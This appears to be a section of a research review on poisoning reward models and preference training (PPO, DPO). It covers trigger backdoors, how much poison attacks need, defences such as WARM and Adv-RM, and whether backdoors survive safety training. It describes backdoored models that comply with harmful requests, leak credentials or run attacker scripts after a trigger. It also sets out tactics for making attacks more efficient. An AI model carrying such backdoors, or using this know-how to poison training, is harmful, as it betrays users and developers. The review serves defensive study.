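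Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the policy with best-of-N. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, trained the model to imitate it, and repeated the process three times. By their criteria, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks with a favourable message, the model ended up mentioning the target in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question, which any user would notice. Unfavourable messages were harder to plant, and five of those attacks reached 3% or less.

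These results also depended on poison in the SFT data, which led the policy to produce the unwanted answers that the reward model then selected. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned policy's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the samples did. They suggest drawing reward-model data and SFT data from separate sources, so that one corrupted dataset can't both produce the unwanted answers and reward them. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they used the clean reward model only to re-rank existing answers, not to train a policy.

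### Finding the bad labels

Wu and colleagues tested three general-purpose defences against their language-model attack, and none had a significant effect, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. One looked for statistical outliers in the data. Another trained a reward model, discarded the pairs with the highest loss and trained again. The third, ALIBI, uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one label, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

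The gradient argument may explain why discarding high-loss pairs fails. Flipped pairs have a high loss while they contradict what the reward model has learned, but their loss falls once the model learns the attacker's rule. ALIBI did better on product-recommendation data with 10% of labels flipped, where it cut the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion to about 40%. Wu and colleagues tested all of these defences against real planted flips, but without a trigger.

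Wu and colleagues place more hope in changing how developers collect labels. About 70 annotators produced the full PKU dataset, so four hostile ones could have corrupted nearly 6% of it. They recommend using more annotators, having several people label each pair, and taking the majority vote.

A more targeted way to find bad labels is to look inside the reward model. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model for safety. This second network breaks the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. The study looked for features much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how closely the strongest of these related to safety, which left 32 of the 16,384 features. The study then scored each preference pair by how strongly those 32 features favoured the chosen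 answer over the rejected one.

Shi and colleagues first used the scores to attack. They trained small Llama reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark that reports safety and general chat separately. Flipping a selected 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered the safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 86.9 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Chat scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Flipping ten times as many labels at random left the safety scores at 92.8 and 93.9, roughly as expected from the balance equation. A developer would notice the selected attack by testing safety separately, but not by looking only at the chat score.

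Cleaning removed the pairs with the lowest scores, in which the features favoured the rejected answer or gave the chosen one little support. Removing 4% of the data this way raised the safety scores to 94.2 and 96.5, compared with 93.0 and 94.3 when 4% was removed at random. The gains are modest, and chance could account for part of them, because flipping 0.5% of labels at random raised the smaller model's score by 0.9 when it should have done slight harm.

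Shi and colleagues removed errors already in the data but did not test the method on labels they had flipped themselves. The method might well catch a crude attack, since a pair labelled in favour of a dangerous answer should get a very low score. But it relies on features from a reward model trained on the same data. If poison has changed how that model processes a triggered prompt, it may also have changed those features.

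### Accurate reward models that score nonsense highly

Most work on reward-model robustness outside the poisoning literature concerns odd answers that score highly for no good reason. If the policy produces such answers during optimisation, training makes them more common. Over-optimisation can arise this way even when the data is honest.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for answers that reward models overrate. They tested three models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, all among the best performers on RewardBench. More than 80% of the time, the search found a pair of answers in which the reward model gave the higher score to the one that a judge, either a person or a strong language model, thought was worse. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

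A reward model can give absurd scores to answers with gibberish in the middle and still have high benchmark accuracy, because accuracy is an average over the kinds of answer in the test set. Few people write such answers, so few test pairs contain them. Accuracy tests miss triggers for the same reason.

The two failures have different causes, so a remedy for high-scoring odd answers may do nothing about planted triggers. An odd answer scores highly because the training data contained nothing like it, whereas a trigger works because the data did contain it, in examples that were all mislabeled in the same way. A policy can also find odd answers by itself, but it encounters a trigger only if the developer's prompts contain one.

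### Combining several reward models

One common remedy is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several reward models and averages their scores. This helps when the models make different mistakes. A more cautious version subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, on the assumption that disagreement signals an unfamiliar answer. According to Bukharin and colleagues' summary of earlier work, ensembles slow over-optimisation but do not prevent it.

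One experiment tested whether reward models disagree more about worse answers. It used a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and measured how far two weaker models disagreed about each answer. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, practically zero, for ordinary answers from an SFT model, and −0.70 for answers designed to exploit the reward model. A penalty for disagreement would therefore help with very unusual answers like these but add noise to the scoring of ordinary ones.

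Poisoned data would be harder for an ensemble of reward models to correct. If every model trains on the same corrupted dataset, they can all learn the same trigger. Their scores on triggered prompts will then be wrong in the same direction, so averaging won't correct them, and the models may disagree too little to set off a penalty. Training each model on labels from a different group of annotators instead might limit a hostile annotator's influence to one model.

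Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the models themselves instead of their scores. They fine-tune M reward models on the same preference data, varying the order of the examples, settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes the SFT checkpoint from which each one starts. They then average the parameters:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The result is one network, which costs no more to run than any of the originals. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce rubbish. It works here because the models share the same pre-training and stay close enough together for the blend to remain accurate. If Acc(φ) is a reward model's accuracy on a test set, Ramé and colleagues found that for any mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1,

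$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a separate preference model. Averaging more reward models also allowed longer training before the summaries got worse.

Ramé and colleagues argue that each training run memorises wrong labels in its own way, while all the runs learn the same general patterns. Averaging the runs' parameters would therefore keep the general patterns and weaken the memorisation. In a test with a quarter of the labels corrupted, averaging the parameters led to less memorisation of wrong labels than averaging the models' scores.

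That is evidence about noise, and they had in mind annotators who are tired, confused or inclined to judge an answer by its length, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence about backdoors. Each run can memorise unrelated mistakes differently, but a backdoor is a simple rule that hundreds of examples support. Every run is likely to learn that rule, and averaging would then preserve it. The inequality above also suggests this. If it also held for triggered pairs marked with the attacker's labels, the averaged model would agree with those labels at least as often as its members do on average. A small experiment could settle this by averaging several reward models trained on Rando and Tramèr's poisoned data and measuring accuracy with the trigger present.

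### Training on adversarial answers

Bukharin and colleagues used the odd answers they found to repair the reward model, in a method called Adv-RM. They first train a separate language model to look for weaknesses. Its own reward depends on the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and on a second reward model, $R_2$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

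The threshold T(x) is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the SFT model's answers to the same prompt. A large constant C keeps the reward low for answers that $R_1$ scores below this threshold, so the attacking model must first exceed it. Above the threshold, the model gets more reward for answers that $R_1$ scores highly and $R_2$ scores very badly. The coefficient λ sets how much $R_2$'s low score counts and is usually greater than 1.

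Bukharin and colleagues kept the answers on which the two models disagreed by an unusual amount. They paired each with an ordinary answer from the SFT model and labeled the ordinary one as chosen, which required no human labeling. They then added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks.

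In tests that used a strong reward model in place of human judgement, the first search had succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts, even when success required that model to place the answer in about the bottom 5%. Two older methods that make small changes to the wording never met that standard. With the repaired reward models, RLHF ran for three times as many steps before over-optimisation appeared. This last result is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the search that supplied the training examples.

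The method was not tested on planted triggers, and it can miss them because it varies the answers but not the prompts. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, no answer it tries will expose the backdoor.

Adv-RM might do better against poison that acts through the answers, as in Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack. Its search for suspiciously high scores could reveal that praising a soft drink scores well in reply to any question. That would depend on where the second reward model came from. In the experiments with a simulated judge, the two models were trained on the same data in a different order, so both would probably have learned to reward praise for the soft drink, and the search would have missed it. For the large public models, Bukharin and colleagues used a separately developed reward model for comparison, which would be much less likely to share the poison.

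## Why does poison in the reward model often fail to reach the policy?

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a reward model that ranked about 70% of triggered pairs in the wrong order still failed to corrupt the policy. The most likely reason is that PPO trains the policy only on answers the policy itself produces. A poisoned reward model may score harmful answers highly, but if the policy almost never produces one, that score has no effect. The size of this obstacle, called the sampling barrier, depends largely on the model that PPO starts from.

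### Rare answers earn no reward

PPO decides how to change the policy by averaging over sampled answers. Leaving aside the limits it places on each update, it moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here A(x, y) is the advantage, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds what the value model predicted. The sum weights each answer by its current probability, so a rare answer has little influence even if its reward is high.

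Suppose the SFT model complies with a harmful request once in a thousand tries, even when the prompt contains the trigger. A thousand samples on triggered prompts would then include one compliant answer on average, with a 37% chance of including none. Poisoning 5% of harmless-base puts the trigger in about 2,130 prompts. One pass over them, with one sample per prompt, would produce about two compliant answers, or about 213 if the SFT model complied one time in ten.

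A low starting probability also slows learning once the first compliant answers appear. Imagine a policy that can only refuse or comply, with a reward model that scores compliance higher by a gap G. Let p be the probability of complying and u its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Following the gradient gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = G\,p\,(1-p)$$

Integrating this from a starting probability $p_0$ gives the time until the policy complies half the time:

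$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

The term in brackets is about 13 for a starting probability of 0.1 and about 1,013 for 0.001. The policy that starts at 0.001 therefore needs about 76 times as much training, and a developer who stops after one epoch may see no backdoor.

Under the same reward, with a KL coefficient β of 0.3 and a reward gap of 4, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of complying by exp(4/0.3), or roughly 600,000. A policy that initially complied once in a thousand tries would then comply more than 99% of the time. The objective therefore favours the attacker, but PPO may stop long before the policy gets near this optimum.

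Researchers who want models to discover new proofs or programs face the same difficulty, as Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) explain in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They describe PPO's exploration as passive, because nothing in the algorithm encourages the model to try unusual answers. They measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any answer's probability above its value under the reference model:

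$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Informally, this is the number of answers a developer must draw from the reference model before a high-reward one turns up by chance, about 1,000 in the example above. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that online DPO, a version of DPO that samples its own answer pairs, can need at least this many reward scores, up to a cap of exp($R_{\max}/\beta$), where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. They then prove a similar lower bound on the computation that any algorithm in their framework needs. Active exploration can reduce the number of scores needed, so a developer who uses it to find better answers might also make rare poisoned answers easier to find. The proofs cover a simplified class of models and unpoisoned rewards, so applying them to poisoning is an inference.

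The argument also fits Wu and colleagues' attack, which promoted a single answer. It succeeded with 1% of the labels flipped, even though an unpoisoned policy rarely gave that answer. The attack had no trigger, so the policy could produce the target answer on any training prompt. If it did so with a probability of 0.5%, 10,000 prompts would yield 50 copies. An attacker whose trigger appears in 5% of prompts has a twentieth as many chances.

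The barrier may also be lower when there are answers between refusal and compliance. A reward model that rewards harm might score an evasive reply above a firm refusal, and a vague hint above the evasive reply. PPO could then move the policy towards full compliance through answers that are each fairly common.

### Poisoning the starting model as well

If the sampling barrier protects the policy, an attacker should be able to get past it by making harmful answers more common before PPO begins. Sanderson and colleagues ran the closest test of this. They poisoned the SFT data, the preference data or both, and used PPO or DPO to train Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on Anthropic's harmless-base comparisons. As in 2023, PPO reused the reward model's training prompts, including those with triggers.

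| SFT data | Later training | Outcome on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of refusals poisoned | None | Complies more than 90% of the time |
| 0.5% of refusals poisoned | Clean DPO | Almost never complies |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | Clean reward model and PPO | Almost never complies |
| Clean | PPO, 5% of preference pairs flipped | Almost never complies |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | PPO, 5% of preference pairs flipped | Often complies, except in one disputed case |
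| Poisoned | Clean DPO, then PPO with 5% of pairs flipped | Backdoor largely suppressed |
| Clean | Poisoned DPO, then PPO with 5% of pairs flipped | Backdoor persists |

The sampling barrier explains this pattern well. With clean SFT data, the policy refuses triggered requests, so the poisoned reward model has few compliant answers to reward. With poisoned SFT data and a clean reward model, the policy learns to comply after the trigger, but harmlessness training suppresses this behavior. When both are poisoned, the policy produces harmful answers and the reward model reinforces them. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, was enough for a reward model with 5% flipped labels to produce a clear difference between triggered and ordinary answers.

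Testing either attack alone makes the pipeline look safe, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". Their experiment with two triggers suggests that the attacks need to share a trigger. One attacker poisoned 1% of Llama-3 8B's refusals with one trigger, and another flipped 3% of the preference pairs with a different one. After PPO, the first trigger had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. The first attacker had made compliance common on prompts where it wasn't rewarded, and the second had caused it to be rewarded on prompts where the policy rarely complied. But this experiment also used less poison than the main one, so the mismatch may not be the only reason the attacks failed.

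Sanderson and colleagues don't report how many of the policy's first samples on triggered prompts were compliant, which would be the direct evidence for the barrier. They measured the SFT backdoor on requests from the collection that supplied their refusal examples, but PPO sampled answers to Anthropic's prompts, where the compliance rate could have been different. They also used a fairly strong KL penalty, which favours an attacker who has already poisoned the starting model.

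The disputed case in the table is Qwen3 1.7B. Sanderson and colleagues call this model "entirely resistant" to the combined attack with PPO, and one chart shows almost no effect even with 10% of preference pairs flipped. But another chart, whose caption names the same model, shows the combined attack largely succeeding. A wrong caption would explain the contradiction, but we can't tell from the paper whether the caption is wrong. The claim that small models resist the combined attack depends on which chart is right. The broader finding that poison has an effect only when both stages contain it doesn't depend on this case, because a separate set of Llama-3 8B results shows the same pattern.

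With DPO, the attacker had to poison the preference data, but poisoning the SFT data as well made the attack more efficient. In Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had a 0% success rate after clean DPO. Flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeded 92.8% of the time with clean SFT data, while flipping 1% of the pairs and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals succeeded 100% of the time. Sanderson and colleagues count both successful attacks as using 1.5% poison, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used all of harmless-base, flipping preferences alone took about 640 poisoned examples and the combined attack about 450, so splitting the poison was even more efficient than they suggest.

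### What the 5% threshold measured

These results suggest that poisoned SFT data may help explain the 2023 threshold. At the 5% rate, Rando and Tramèr's SFT data included about 2,130 examples in which a trigger came before the answer that annotators had rejected, nearly a hundred times as many poisoned SFT examples as were needed with Llama-3 8B in the later study. Their examples were weaker because an attacker hadn't written the answers and some rejected answers in harmless-base are barely worse than the chosen ones. Still, they may have made harmful answers common enough for PPO to sample.

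Rando and Tramèr found no universal backdoor after SFT alone, but that doesn't rule this out. They tested each model with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at every step. A model whose compliance rate had risen from 0.1% to 10% could still refuse every time under greedy decoding. PPO usually samples answers at random, so about 10% of its samples would comply.

The 5% figure is therefore best read as the rate an attacker needs when poisoning both the SFT data and the preference data with the same trigger. The threshold may be higher with clean SFT data, although Rando and Tramèr's claim that their attack still works in that case could be true of their own models. Their clean SFT examples included the chosen answers from harmless-base, some of which are unsafe, so their starting model may have complied with harmful requests fairly often even without poisoning. Sanderson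 and colleagues' model had learned from 4,500 explicit refusals. How firmly a model refuses before PPO could matter as much as the number of flipped labels.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor or only silence it?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean alignment training deactivates an SFT backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor appears in the final model when they also poison the preference data. But in those runs, they trained on poisoned preferences from the first step of alignment, when the SFT backdoor was still active. The result therefore can't show that a backdoor returns after being deactivated.

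Their three-stage pipeline is a better test, and it gave the opposite result. After clean DPO had suppressed the SFT backdoor in Llama-3 8B, PPO with 5% of preference pairs flipped failed to revive it, and the results for Qwen3 8B were similar. Clean DPO had either removed the backdoor or made harmful answers too rare for PPO to find. A low success rate is consistent with both. Even if none of 250 test prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

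The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave after a trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors persisted through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour better hidden. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the backdoors, which made models write insecure code, stayed active through PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

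Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, reached a more mixed result. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then applied clean SFT and DPO. They tested four attacks:

- A trigger that makes the model write gibberish survived, and in some models it worked on every prompt. It persisted even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned.
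- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions survived, and models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten extraction prompt.
- False beliefs and product preferences, which needed no trigger, survived.
- A universal jailbreak backdoor did not measurably survive, although the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training. A small share of poison scattered through pre-training probably instills the behavior less strongly. They also suspect that their own models, trained on about 5% of the data used for a full version, weren't capable enough to learn a coherent jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak's failure to survive safety training is weaker evidence that such training works than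 it seems.

The planted behaviour matters too. Zhan and colleagues analyse what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably misbehaves after the trigger, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ be the loss on clean data. For a small step of size η,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$$

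Clean training weakens the backdoor when its gradient opposes the backdoor's, and barely affects it when the two gradients are unrelated. This could explain why the jailbreak was the only attack that did not survive. Zhang and colleagues drew both its harmful requests and their later safety examples from Anthropic's data, so safety training taught the model to refuse the same kind of request that the poison had taught it to answer. Nothing in that training dealt with writing gibberish or repeating private instructions.

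In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of three small Qwen3 models, then trained the models on clean data as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's script when it met the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The DPO stage used Anthropic's safety comparisons, the same source of preferences that clean DPO had used to suppress Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor. Those comparisons train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation and have little bearing on which commands it should run.

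A prompt counts as a success here if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command, so these success rates aren't comparable with rates based on one attempt. An average rate of 8% per attempt could give 92.7% over 32 attempts. The measure still suits a backdoor whose trigger an agent may encounter many times. The final rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

The form of the poison also made a large difference. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 92.7% when the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, but 3.2% when they showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned way of replying but leaves a learned belief intact, though they haven't tested this explanation directly.

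### What reinforcement learning cannot correct

The sampling barrier can also protect a backdoor, because PPO can't penalise an answer it never samples. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, the policy may never misbehave during training, and even a perfectly accurate reward model will have no bad answers to score low. Safety training can still weaken the backdoor if refusals learned on ordinary prompts carry over to triggered ones, as seems to have happened in Sanderson and colleagues' runs with clean PPO.

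Zhan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had little effect on a backdoor already in the starting model. They considered a developer who builds a programming agent on another company's model, as Cursor did when it based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that made them send out secret credentials after a trigger, and it worked 100% of the time. Clean SFT on programming tasks cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After GRPO with rewards for solving the tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

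In a harder test, with the trigger early in the task, GRPO appeared to raise the 30-billion-parameter model's rate from 6% to 12%. The test had only 100 cases with one attempt at each, so the increase could be due to chance. The other figures stayed stable, which is more informative. The rewards were for programming tasks, so the backdoor probably rarely activated during GRPO training.

An attacker who supplies the starting model can also prepare it for the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model before release, which strengthened the backdoor and reduced its conflict with ordinary programming data. The backdoor succeeded 74% of the time after clean SFT and 76% after GRPO, while the model solved the same share of benchmark tasks as the version with the unrefined backdoor.

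| Study | Where the backdoor began | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning after pre-training | SFT, RLHF, adversarial training | Backdoors stayed active |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pre-training data | SFT, DPO | Three of four attacks, but not the jailbreak |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Up to 2% of refusals in SFT data | DPO or PPO | Almost no compliance |
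| Zhan and colleagues | Third-party starting model | SFT, GRPO | 7% to 20% success, or 76% in the refined 7B model |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pre-training data | SFT, DPO, GRPO | 92.7% over 32 attempts with the file-path trigger, 4B model |

More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, though slowly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell gradually from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. Zhan and colleagues found that further SFT on the same clean data weakened the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter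 model but didn't eliminate it.

It is uncertain whether larger starting models carry more risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the final success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhan and colleagues saw no such trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that triggers gibberish during pre-training in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A developer therefore can't count on a bigger pre-training dataset to dilute the poison before RLHF begins.

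## Is DPO easier to poison than PPO, and can its loss be made robust?

PPO can reward a harmful answer only if the policy produces one. DPO has no such limit because its answers come from the dataset. Each DPO step makes the answer marked as chosen more likely relative to the one marked as rejected, even if the model would rarely have written the chosen answer itself.

The gradient shows the difference. Write $y_+$ for the answer the dataset marks as chosen, which in a flipped pair is the harmful one, and $y_-$ for the answer it marks as rejected. If $\Delta_\theta = \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_+) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_-)$, then

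$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for $y_+$ and $y_-$.

PPO's gradient weights each answer by its current probability, but DPO's does not. When DPO training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero and the weight σ(−$\Delta_\theta$) is one half for every pair. This is true whether the model would give the chosen answer one time in ten or one time in a million.

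Take again a policy that can only refuse or comply, and train it with DPO on triggered pairs that all mark compliance as chosen. If it starts with a probability $p_0$ of complying, the time until it complies half the time is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{e^{z_0} + z_0 - 1}{\beta^2}, \qquad z_0 = \beta\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With β at 0.1, a policy that starts at 0.001 needs about 3.6 times as much DPO training as one that starts at 0.1. Under PPO, the factor was about 76. Firm refusal before preference training therefore hinders a poisoning attacker much less under DPO than under PPO.

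In a real model, unlike the toy policy, DPO can lower the probability of both answers and raise that of some third answer, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two. The barrier is missing because training uses a fixed dataset, not because of the loss itself. In online DPO, the model would have to sample a harmful answer before training could reinforce it.

### Where the 0.5% figure comes from

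Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report that an attacker can plant a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data, whereas PPO requires poisoning at least 4%. They ran no PPO experiments and took the 4% figure from Rando and Tramèr's study.

They repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on harmless-base with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In some runs they flipped pairs at random. In others they trained a model on the clean dataset and used it to select the pairs whose flips should have the most influence.

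Harm was measured in two ways on 200 test prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The second measure was how much a clean reward model's score dropped when the prompt contained the trigger. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with pair counts calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Poisoning rate (share of harmless-base) | Flipped pairs | GPT-4 rating, random flips: epoch 2 → 5 | GPT-4 rating, selected flips: epoch 2 → 5 | Score drop at epoch 5, random | Score drop at epoch 5, selected |
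|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 1.99 → 2.30 | 1.79 → 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 1.99 → 2.26 | 2.09 → 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | about 425 | 1.98 → 2.20 | 2.50 → 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 2.45 → 3.43 | 4.18 → 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 2.93 → 2.93 | 3.98 → 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

With DPO, random flips at 0.5% had no detectable effect on either measure, even after five epochs. At 4% they had a clear effect, but only after several epochs. In Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiments, random flips worked at 5% after one epoch and at 3% after two. DPO and PPO therefore had roughly the same threshold for random poisoning in these two studies.

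The 0.5% figure depends on selecting the pairs and on long training. After two epochs, the selected flips had barely changed GPT-4's rating. After five, they matched 4% random flips on that rating (3.42 against 3.43), but not on the reward model's score. The two measures also differ on whether 5% random poison did more harm than 4%, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

An ordinary annotator would find this selection hard to make, because it requires a model already trained on the finished, clean dataset. It also has to be the right model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, but those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with either. Flipping 0.5% of pairs was also close to the minimum needed for the attack. In Mistral, the selected flips lowered the score by 1.62 at that rate and by 4.57 at 1%.

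Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from this kind of efficient attack, and they note that selecting pairs by reward gap didn't help Rando and Tramèr. This is weak evidence, because Rando and Tramèr drew that conclusion about reward models, not policies trained with PPO. The headline result therefore compares carefully selected poison in DPO with random poison in PPO.

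Without a trigger, the attack was impractical even when the attacker selected which pairs to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the pairs in harmless-base to get the same effect as flipping 50% at random. We would expect this from the balance equation for reward models, since DPO's loss has the same form.

### The same models and data

Sanderson and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both algorithms on the same preference data, with randomly placed poison and clean SFT data. Flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs gave the attack a 92.8% success rate with DPO in Qwen3 1.7B, while flipping 5% almost never worked with PPO.

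This comparison is the best evidence that DPO is easier to poison, and it matches what the sampling barrier predicts. But it doesn't give a reliable ratio between the two thresholds. Pathmanathan and colleagues' headline result exaggerates the gap because only the DPO attack used selected poison. Rando and Tramèr, however, also poisoned their SFT data, which may have lowered their PPO threshold, and correcting for that would widen the gap.

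It is less clear why 1.5% random poison worked so well for Sanderson and colleagues when 1% did nothing for Pathmanathan and colleagues. The two studies used different models and measures of success. LoRA may also have slowed how quickly the model learned the backdoor, but neither study tested this.

### A theoretical result that seems to favour DPO

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that the further the attacker's target policy is from the reference model, the more poisoned pairs the attacker needs against DPO relative to RLHF with a separate reward model.

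Their attacker adds new preference pairs and wants training to end close to a chosen target policy. The attacker knows the whole training set-up and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in their features, the numbers that describe a prompt and an answer. Rewards are a weighted sum of these features, and policies are log-linear, which means that

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)\big)$$

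where ψ(x, y) is a fixed list of features and θ holds the weights. A real language model learns its own features during training, so it isn't log-linear.

The simplest case has no honest data at all. Suppose the attacker supplies n identical pairs, and a penalty of strength λ pulls the weights towards their starting values. Training stops when the push from the pairs balances this pull. If z is the gap between the two answers in each pair, the balance for the reward model is

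$$n\,z\,\sigma(-z) = \lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2$$

where $\omega^\dagger$ is the list of reward weights that would produce the target policy. The attacker wants z σ(−z) to be as large as possible, and its maximum is about 0.278. The same reasoning applies to DPO, with the distance from the reference weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ to the target weights $\theta^\dagger$ in place of $\omega^\dagger$. Ignoring rounding and any tolerance for missing the target, this gives

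$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \approx \frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2}{0.278}, \qquad n_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{0.278}$$

If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the exact solution of the RLHF objective implies that $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. DPO then needs 1/β² times as many poisoned pairs as PPO, or 100 times as many when β is 0.1. But much of this advantage comes from using the same λ to penalise both sets of weights, even though the reward weights have to move only β times as far as the policy weights. A developer who chose the two penalties separately could shrink or reverse the advantage.

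Honest data weakens the result further, because Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO falls by one for every honest pair. With a large dataset, the bound may drop to zero or below, where it is uninformative. For a dataset the size of harmless-base, λ times the squared distance would have to exceed about 11,800 for the bound to be positive. Nika and colleagues consider this condition mild because an attacker's target usually differs greatly from the reference model.

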